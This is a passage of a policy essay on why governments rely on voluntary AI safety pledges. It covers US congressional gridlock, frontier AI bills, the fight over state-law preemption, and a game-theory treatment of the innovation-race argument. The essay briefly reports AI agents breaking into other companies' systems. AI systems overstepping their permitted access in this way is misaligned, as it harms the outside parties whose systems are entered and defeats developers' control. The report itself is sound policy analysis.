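Getting access back took weeks of diplomacy. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan credited talks with the US government and the developers, including a gathering that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations General Assembly. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A UK parliamentary committee has also found that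 AISI depends on voluntary cooperation. The September episode suggests that a foreign government can interrupt that cooperation even when the company is willing.

### What a law requires its authors to know

Lawmakers can write some rules for a model without understanding it in detail. A statute can require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents without specifying which capabilities are dangerous or how to test for them. Several US states have passed laws of this kind with little testing capacity of their own. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a wave of state legislation on transparency plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits.

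The Trump administration seems to accept that officials can ask for incident reports without fully understanding AI models. According to The Business Times, its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created in October 2026, said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. That statement may not be legally binding. Disclosure rules are limited, however, because a developer that never tests for a danger has nothing to disclose about it.

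For rules that need more detail, a legislature can set a general duty and let a regulator fill in and revise the technical content. The June order already works this way. It leaves the threshold for a covered frontier model to the NSA's director and a benchmark that officials must maintain, rather than setting a size or test score. A statute could copy that design and make participation compulsory. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for industry, raises the fair concern that new capabilities also emerge faster than agencies can write rules. Delegation shortens the lag but does not remove it. It also makes the regulator's capacity more important, because an agency with CAISI's budget and turnover of directors would struggle to keep a threshold up to date.

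Pledges, like laws, fall behind the technology. The White House rewrote the scope of its 2023 commitments faster than any legislature could have amended a statute, but nobody revised the text afterward. A pledge is easier to amend than a law only if someone is responsible for amending it. If a statute takes years to pass, governments have a reason to start drafting it early.

Officials also need the same expertise to check a pledge as to check a rule. If nobody in government can judge the quality of a developer's hacking tests, a promise to run them is as hard to verify as a legal duty to run them, although a law at least lets officials demand the evidence. The White House avoided the problem in 2023 by not monitoring the companies, and the administration has not said how it will monitor those that signed the 2026 accord, according to La Nación. If the accord's outside auditors do the checking,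 someone still has to judge whether they are competent. California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors.

Testing methods are also immature. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Earlier methods assessed only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake made along the way. This is a problem for legislators who want to make such tests mandatory, and equally for officials checking whether a company has kept its promise to test.

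Legislation is also one of the main ways for a government to get the technical capacity that, on this argument, it must have before it legislates. In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute can also compel companies to give the government access to their models. On the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI called for a binding national framework in which CAISI would test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suggests that business interests probably influenced that position, since mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

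Some defenders of voluntary access worry that companies would cooperate less if the law required them to. De Zoete says that AISI talks with developers daily, and no statute can order that kind of informal help. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. But OpenAI's proposal suggests that at least one leading developer would accept compulsory testing, and a statute could set a minimum level of access while leaving informal cooperation in place.

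A legal testing requirement would do less for the UK than for the United States. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but this would not apply when a company offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. It also could not protect a company from a conflicting demand from the US government. Congress does not face these limits with companies based in the United States, so lack of access to models is a weaker reason not to legislate there.

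### The risk of fixing the wrong requirements

Defenders of waiting can reply that an early law may be worse than none if it requires the wrong things. In May 2024, for example, AISI reported that none of the five models it tested could complete complex, time-consuming tasks without human oversight. All of them were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and several answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhDs. If a legislature had made tests based on those findings mandatory that summer, they would probably have focused on what chatbots say and how easily users bypass their safeguards. By the summer of 2026, the most serious incidents involved agents that had broken into outside systems, and those tests would have revealed little about that danger.

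A law that requires outdated tests can do lasting harm. Companies would spend money on those tests, the public might assume that complying companies' AI systems are safe, and lawmakers would have to win another majority to amend the law. A voluntary commitment with the same flaw is easier to abandon.

Limited technical capacity is a good objection to statutes that prescribe particular tests or thresholds. It is a much weaker objection to requiring companies to report incidents, publish safety practices or admit government testers, because those duties remain useful whatever the next danger is. Lawmakers can also limit the damage from a bad rule by requiring a review after a few years or setting an expiry date, although an expiry date is risky in a legislature that struggles to pass laws.

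Waiting to legislate is worthwhile only if a government learns in the meantime and its lawmakers hear what it has learned. In the United States, Congress lacks much of that knowledge because the framework is secret and CAISI's reports are unpublished. Limited capacity is a weaker explanation for the UK, where AISI has spent three years testing models and advising ministers. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, the government should have moved closer to a law as AISI learned more. On September 23, 2026, Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, that the government was still examining how its regulatory framework needed to respond and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

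## Legislative gridlock in the United States

The gridlock explanation is that a president may want a law and know roughly what to put in it, but settle for pledges because Congress can't pass one. Some members of Congress share Sunak's view that lawmakers should understand AI better before they regulate it, but many others have already written bills. By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Congress has passed none that imposes safety duties on frontier developers.

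### Who can stop a federal AI law

The best-known account of gridlock is *Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis. A proposed law passes only if every veto player prefers it to the existing law. Adding veto players, or moving their preferences further apart, usually leaves fewer proposals that can pass. Gridlock occurs when no proposal can pass, which can keep a law in place even if nobody likes it.

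Suppose AI laws are rated from 0 (no rules for developers) to 10 (very strict rules), and current law is at 2. A senator whose ideal is 8 will accept any stricter law, because even a 10 is closer to 8 than 2 is. A senator whose ideal is 3 will accept nothing above 4, because anything stricter is further from 3 than current law is. These two can agree on a modest law. But if a president whose ideal is 1 must also agree, nothing stricter can pass, because any stricter law is further from 1 than current law is. Real bills differ in more than strictness, and Congress has been just as divided over how to treat state laws.

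Under the Constitution, the House, the Senate and the president can each block a federal bill. The House decides by simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. In the Senate, a minority can filibuster a bill by prolonging debate to prevent a vote, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to end the debate. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two thirds of the members voting in each chamber override the president.

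Party leaders and committee chairs can also stop a bill by leaving it off the agenda. A committee chair decides whether a bill gets a markup, the session in which members amend it and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader then largely control whether it comes to a vote. Either chamber can overrule its leaders and chairs, but seldom does.

By objecting, a single senator can stop the Senate from passing a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual steps. The bill survives the objection, but its supporters then have to take the slow route through committee, debate and a 60-vote threshold.

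### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 3, 2026, and the new Congress convenes in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The table compares the new Congress with the two before it, counting independents with the party they caucus with.

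| Congress | President | House majority | Senate | Senators needed from the other party to reach 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Biden | Republican | Democrats 51–49 | 9 Republicans |
| 2025–26 | Trump | Republican | Republicans 53–47 | 7 Democrats |
| 2027–28 | Trump | Democratic | Democrats 56–44 | 4 Republicans |

If Democrats vote together, they can pass a bill in the House with 41 votes to spare and need only four Republicans to end a filibuster in the Senate. Four Republican senators have shown interest in binding rules of some kind. Josh Hawley of Missouri supports mandatory testing before release, John Kennedy of Louisiana wants developers to install an emergency off switch, and Ted Cruz of Texas and John Thune of South Dakota have worked with a Democrat on a bill about catastrophic risk. But the four have not united behind any one of these bills.

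Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would then need 11 of the 44 Republican senators (25%) and 31 of the 173 House Republicans (18%). The House figure would fall to 28 if Democrats also won the three seats missing from the count. Each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed.

The president's opposition therefore makes it much harder to win enough votes in the Senate. Democrats could abolish the filibuster for legislation with a simple majority, but that wouldn't help against a veto, because a bill with the 67 votes needed to override one already has the 60 needed to end debate.

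Lawmakers could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation or a spending bill, as the National Law Review points out. The president can't veto part of a bill, so to block the AI rules he would have to reject the whole bill. Members of both parties are trying this with limits on chip exports to China, and House leaders of both parties support adding them to this year's defence bill.

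### What Congress has done since 2023

The Senate responded to the first wave of generative AI mainly by holding meetings. In late July 2023, just after the first White House pledges, Axios reported that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, planned to pass a comprehensive framework in the "coming months". Several senators welcomed the pledges but said they were no substitute for a law. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to Biden that responsibility for making laws ultimately lay with Congress.

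In autumn 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and a bipartisan working group held the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings with technology executives, researchers and advocates. The group's 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The report left Senate committees to draft any rules, and no comprehensive bill passed.

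Congress has acted on narrower harms. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent. It was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) as of August 2026, though the law firm's list is selective. Two bills to protect children from chatbots also won unanimous committee votes. One is the CHATBOT Act, by Cruz and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*), and the other is the GUARD Act (Hampton Roads Messenger, *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bill Protecting Children from AI*). The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to protect children, among other things, so the president was unlikely to object.

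Bills on frontier models have made less progress. On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about advanced systems before deploying them (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, and only one of the committee's 28 members co-sponsored it (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Nearly a year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

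Warner's first frontier bill, introduced in July 2026, went to the same committee. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the bill would have given the National Security Agency access to a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* lists no committee activity on it.

Party divisions explain only part of this record, since Republicans don't uniformly oppose regulation. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (April 2026) argued that Republican bills tended to regulate the development of models, while Democratic bills tended to target people who misused them. That description already looks dated because Democrats wrote several of the main frontier AI bills that followed.

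Republican senators have blocked one another's AI bills. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy sought unanimous consent to speed up his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models to have a "kill switch" controlled by the developer. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate was so broad it could cover search engines and medical software. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Two weeks later, Cruz alone blocked a bill from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

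### The fight over state laws

Congress has been divided since 2025 over whether a federal AI law should preempt, or override, stricter state rules. Republican leaders and large technology companies have mostly wanted preemption, while Democrats have mostly wanted a federal minimum that states can exceed.

In 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's budget package. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the ban was a matter of national security and would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", according to StateScoop. Opponents answered that Congress shouldn't block state protections before passing its own laws on privacy and children's safety. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years, but Blackburn withdrew her support, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to MS NOW's *Congress won’t block states from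 regulating AI*.

The ban's failure is hard to blame on the filibuster. Special budget rules let the Senate pass the package by simple majority, so the 53 Republicans could have kept the ban without Democratic votes if they had agreed among themselves. The 99–1 margin exaggerates the opposition, since most of the ban's supporters must have voted to remove it once the deal collapsed.

The White House then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that threatened to withhold federal funds from states over such laws. Schatz and five other Democratic senators responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would block the order, according to Maui Now. In March 2026 the administration again asked Congress for a uniform national framework, and Senator Mark Warner's office cited the 99–1 vote in response.

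State legislators of both parties have also resisted preemption. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing a House draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They warned that technology companies would use such a clause in court to get state measures struck down.

In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, observed that state laws differ and that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits. Each new state law also makes compromise harder by changing what the two sides lose if Congress does nothing. A Democrat who likes California's law may prefer no federal law to a weak one that overrides it, while a Republican who dislikes California's law gains little from a federal minimum standard that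 would leave it in force and add new duties. Both can want a federal law and still prefer the current situation to the other's bill.

Preempting state laws can divide even lawmakers who write a bill together. Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the CAISI bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, in 2026. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would preserve state rules that protect minors. On November 19, after the elections, Trahan published a revision that would let more protective state laws stand. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that she might go ahead without him.

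### The Warner bill

In September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, the Senate seemed closer to a frontier AI law than ever before. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that, according to its sources, only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz, Thune (then majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were still writing it. The draft included a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

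Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that negotiators soon disagreed about how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said that the two sides had no agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between an election and the new Congress. Everett and Gold (2026) quoted him in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* as saying he was "frustrated by that".

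Warner was reviewing that bill but had not endorsed it. In a mid-September Reuters interview, published in The Straits Times as *'I'm not a doomer'*, he called it well-intentioned but said much of it concerned reporting incidents after they happened. He wanted Congress to pass safety protocols by the end of the year and leave broader questions for later. His criticism doesn't fit well with Reuters' finding that the draft included a power to block models, although negotiators were still changing the text.

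On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. Roll Call reports that it would:

- create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls
- give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release
- require developers to have safety plans
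- require them to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security

Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible. He said no member of either party he had spoken to thought Congress could stand still, and that if it failed on safety it might miss the chance to deal with other problems such as jobs and liability. Schatz asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed to incidents AI companies had recently disclosed and said the bill could be part of a broader approach to keeping control of the technology.

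Cruz objected, saying that he shared the concerns about safety but that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws, and he described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. He objected to the procedure too, saying that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner" and that both parties should be involved.

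Cruz's complaint about procedure has some merit. The bill didn't yet have a number, and passing it by unanimous consent would have skipped committee scrutiny and amendments. Its sponsors were all Democrats, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. But Cruz chaired the committee that had held Warner's earlier bill since July, so he could have given the subject the open hearing he said it needed.

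The objection to the board's power is about design. A board that writes standards, examines models and enforces the rules can act quickly, but a company may reasonably want an independent check on the board's decisions. Congress could address that concern by letting developers appeal to a court, while keeping the board's early access to models. The dispute over state laws was harder to settle through design changes, because Cruz wanted those laws overridden and most Democrats did not.

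Warner probably expected an objection. Five weeks before an election, a request that any senator could refuse was an easy way to make Republicans oppose a safety bill in public. The episode shows only that the bill lacked unanimous support, which is much harder to get than 60 votes. Nobody knows how many senators would have voted for it.

The same afternoon, Trump and six executives signed their voluntary accord at the White House. Speaker Mike Johnson, who had joined them for lunch, promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing his bill and expected Congress to be away until after the elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

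### Where the bills stand in December 2026

No frontier safety bill has passed either chamber of Congress. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on preemption or on which core ideas could make it into a final law.

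| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits, safety assessments and incident reports; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In the House; authors divided over changes |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft | Cruz and Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Impose a duty of care and override state laws | No final agreement |
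| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, Schatz, Kim (D) | Create a safety board with 45 days' access before release | Cruz blocked fast passage |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Require developers to submit information before deployment | In committee since 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D) | Require a shutdown capability that the Homeland Security Secretary could order companies to use | Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
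| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both chambers |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several more proposals. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, which gave it some of the broad support a bill needs to survive a filibuster. However, Trahan's changes may cost it Republican votes.

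Democrats will control the agenda in January, but they don't agree on how to regulate AI. Their proposals range from technical standards to bank-style federal charters for AI companies, according to the National Law Review. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Other Democrats would put liability first or ban superintelligence.

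Members of Congress also disagree about who should write the law. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee on AI to bring the work together. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a similar idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supports a joint committee, lost the December 1 leadership election to Schumer, who has not taken a position on the proposal.

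The elections removed some obstacles, since Republican committee chairs and leaders will no longer decide which bills come to a vote. Nat Purser works on US policy for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours mandatory audits. She told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress. But the Democrats have neither the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster nor the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they still need votes from Republican senators and probably the president's support.

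### Biden, Trump and the limits of the explanation

Biden is the better case for the gridlock explanation. He repeatedly asked Congress for AI legislation and accepted voluntary pledges from companies in the meantime. To pass a law, he needed the votes of a Republican-controlled House and nine Republican senators. In October 2023, he used the Defense Production Act to impose binding reporting duties without Congress, which is further evidence that his requests for legislation were sincere.

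Gridlock only partly explains the reliance on voluntary commitments in those years. The White House collected the first pledges only months into its work on generative AI, before Congress had voted down any AI legislation, so officials were reacting to the gridlock they expected. In the Senate, Schumer's group held its forums and then recommended a large spending programme. Democratic leaders never forced a vote on binding rules, so Republicans had no comprehensive safety bill to block on the floor. Those leaders may have avoided a vote because they expected to lose, which would itself be an effect of gridlock, but they may also have had other priorities or been unsure what to propose.

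Congressional gridlock is a much weaker explanation for Trump's reliance on voluntary commitments. He rescinded Biden's reporting rules and made his own testing order voluntary, and neither decision needed a vote in Congress. His administration also opposed state legislation, which doesn't depend on Congress. In February 2026 it wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate.

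Trump also had an easier path to a law than Biden did. His party controlled both chambers in 2025 and 2026, and he needed seven Democratic senators to end a filibuster. Many Democrats were already asking for binding rules, so he could probably have won seven votes for mandatory testing as long as he didn't insist on overriding state laws in return, but he didn't try. For most of his term, the main obstacle to a federal safety law was Trump, together with Republicans who followed his lead.

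Trump's opposition helped to cause the gridlock in Congress even without a veto, because Republicans had little reason to spend floor time on a bill they expected him to reject. Some also had their own doubts. Of two House Republicans who spoke to Reuters in September, one wanted to let the private sector compete first and the other favoured limited government. Trump preferred pledges to a binding rule, so it would be misleading to say that gridlock forced him to accept them. His preference had other reasons, including the race with China.

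The UK also weakens the gridlock explanation, since a government there with a large parliamentary majority has not passed a frontier AI law either. Gridlock is at most one reason governments rely on pledges, and it better explains the years when a president was asking for a law.

The positions reverse in January, when a Congress that wants binding rules will face a president who has resisted them. Trump wants a national law that overrides state laws, which only Congress can fully provide. If he accepted mandatory safety duties in exchange, Democrats would need four Republican senators instead of the eleven required to override a veto, but they would have to give up state laws that many of them want to keep.

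## Fear of losing an innovation race

When Trump cancelled the 90-day testing order in May 2026, he said he was worried about America's lead over China. Cruz raised the same rivalry when he blocked Warner's bill. Both relied on the innovation race argument, which has four premises:

1. Binding rules slow the developers that have to follow them.
2. A country whose developers slow down loses investment, or its technical lead, to rivals.
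3. The rivals will not adopt similar rules.
4. What the country loses is worse than the risk that the rules would have avoided.

All four have to be true for the argument to hold. If rivals adopt the same rules, for example, every developer slows down and nobody falls behind. The argument also gives governments a reason to prefer pledges to doing nothing. A company can set aside a pledge that starts to hinder its work, so pledges do little to slow the country down.

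### How officials make the argument

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known version of this argument at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He attributed American investment to "an open regulatory environment" and expected the United States to attract more than half of the world's roughly $700 billion in AI spending in 2028. He also said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, burdened small firms with endless compliance costs and had led some to block European users.

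Vance also made a threat, saying that some foreign governments were considering tighter rules for American technology companies and that America "cannot and will not accept that". A government that held back from regulating after this speech may have feared American retaliation more than the loss of its own AI industry, and the UK has had its own reasons to stay aligned with Washington. Neither the US nor the UK signed the summit's closing statement, but China, India and France did, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025).

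The White House turned the argument into policy in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan, excerpted with expert comments in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It claimed that the United States is in a race for global dominance, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards, and that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out AI-related funds, and officials to review FTC investigations begun under Biden, as well as settled FTC cases, for burdens on AI innovation. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thought the funding condition was meant to achieve much the same effect as the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress had just dropped.

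Trump said at the launch that the United States would do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", according to TIME. Taken literally, this implies the fourth premise, because no safety risk could then outweigh losing the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his 2026 statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as an example of the race narrative.

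Biden's officials were also worried about China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who wrote that every background conversation with his senior team "came back to China". Yet Biden imposed reporting requirements on developers, which Trump later removed. Fear of China therefore did not rule out binding rules, at least light ones.

The argument can weaken a law even after it has passed, as in the EU. In April 2025 the European Commission asked how it could reduce the burden of the AI Act, especially on smaller firms, according to law professor Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The postponement took effect six days before the first of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. They now start on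 December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for some systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Competitiveness was one motive for the EU's delay of the AI Act's high-risk duties, but the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were also late. The EU might have postponed the duties for that reason alone. It kept the law itself, and the high-risk duties are separate from the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers.

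### A game between two governments

A simple game shows why two governments might both avoid legislation even if both would like it everywhere. Governments A and B each decide whether to pass a frontier AI law. In the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B legislates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A legislates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The choice between legislating and holding back can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma between two governments, A and B. If B legislates, A gets a payoff of 3 by legislating too and 4 by holding back. If B does not legislate, A gets 1 by legislating and 2 by holding back. A does better without a law in both cases, and so does B. Neither legislates, so each gets 2, although both would get 3 if both legislated.

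The payoffs are invented, but breaking them down shows what drives the result. Suppose each country starts with 2. Each law makes AI safer for both countries, which adds 1 to each payoff, but takes 1 from the country that passes it. If only one country has a law, business worth 1 also moves from that country to the other. A government that legislates alone then gets 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, while its rival gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If both legislate, each gets 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3.

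In this version of the game, a government gains from legislating whenever the safety benefit to its own country is greater than the cost of the law plus the business at stake. Here the benefit is 1 and the cost and business at stake add up to 2, so legislating leaves the government worse off. The result changes if the law is cheaper or if customers prefer products from a country that checks them.

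| Version | Cost of the law | Business that moves | Both legislate | One legislates: it gets / rival gets | Neither legislates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 to the rival | 3 each | 1 / 4 | 2 each | Neither legislates |
| Cheaper law | 0.25 | 0.25 to the rival | 3.75 each | 2.5 / 3.25 | 2 each | Both legislate |
| Trusted products | 1 | 0.5 to the country with the law | 3 each | 2.5 / 2.5 | 2 each | Both legislate |

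In the second and third versions, each government does better by passing a law, whatever the other does. So the race argument depends on two quantities that researchers could try to measure.

The argument about trusted products has some support from industry. At the signing of the 2026 accord, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But he was defending a voluntary arrangement, and a company can try to earn trust without a law. A law adds to that trust if customers can't judge a model's safety themselves and would rely on a public check.

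Governments also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each agrees to keep its law as long as the other does, and to repeal it permanently if the other stops. Breaking the agreement brings a payoff of 4 for one year and 2 every year after, while keeping it brings 3 every year. Let δ be the weight a government gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2. A government that gives next year at least half the weight of this year can therefore keep its law, provided it can see whether the other is enforcing its own.

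Many people who make the race argument would reject this version because they think the race may end. If the first country to build superintelligence could win permanently, other countries would have no later rounds in which to punish it.

### Free-riding on other countries and on companies

The game also contains free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. A country without a law still gains 1 from its rival's law, and this can stop legislation even if no business moves. Suppose a law costs 1.5 and nothing else changes. A government that legislates alone gets 1.5, which is less than the 2 it gets if nobody legislates. So neither would act, even though each would get 2.5 if both did.

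Small countries have the most reason to free-ride, since their own laws would do little to change how the leading developers behave. They can also benefit from other states' testing. The UK funds AISI, which shares its findings with allied governments, so an ally without an institute gets some of that protection for free.

Governments can also free-ride on companies' safety work. Developers already spend money on red-teaming and security because an accident would hurt their business. The more they do on their own, the less a law would add, but passing it remains just as hard politically. A pledge formalizes an arrangement in which the companies pay for the safety work and the state doesn't have to fund a regulator or fight an industry in the legislature.

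This works only as long as companies keep spending, and they have a free-riding problem too. One developer's safety research can help all of them, but a developer that does less may release its model sooner. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A government relying on a company's caution may find out too late that the company was less cautious than expected.

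The White House also writes about free-riding, but on technology rather than safety. *America's AI Action Plan* aims to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". If rivals can do that easily, an American lead is worth less than the race argument implies.

### How much binding rules slow developers

The cost of a frontier safety law depends heavily on what it requires. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident takes staff time but need not delay a model. If a law made ten developers each hire 100 people at $300,000 a year, it would cost them $300 million a year in total, about 0.3% of the $109 billion that Abiri gives for US private AI investment in 2024. Requiring government approval before release could cost far more, because a developer might lose months of sales.

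China provides one of the few examples of an AI-specific rule causing a delay. Its measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require security assessments and algorithm registration. Abiri cites work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, according to which Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed the assessment. Yet eleven companies had reportedly received approval within three weeks of the measures taking effect, and by March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 services. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once companies knew what paperwork to submit. This suggests that a new approval system can cause serious delays at first and much smaller ones later.

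Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds innovation up. Some of his evidence is weak for this purpose. IBM reported that new data standards cut by 58% the time it needed to clear outside data for use, but IBM sells AI governance products, and the standards have little to do with testing for dangerous capabilities. British financial firms that took part in a regulatory sandbox, which lets selected companies test products under supervision, raised 15% more money. A sandbox makes ordinary rules easier to deal with, so its success does not show that adding rules helps. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but they were referring to digital assets.

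Other evidence supports the first premise. Abiri accepts that poorly designed rules cause harm, and says the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. Small banks suffered disproportionately. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar whose work he uses, also accepts that digital regulation imposes real costs, particularly on smaller firms. But most frontier AI proposals apply only to developers of the largest models, so these examples are weaker evidence about companies that can already afford to train one.

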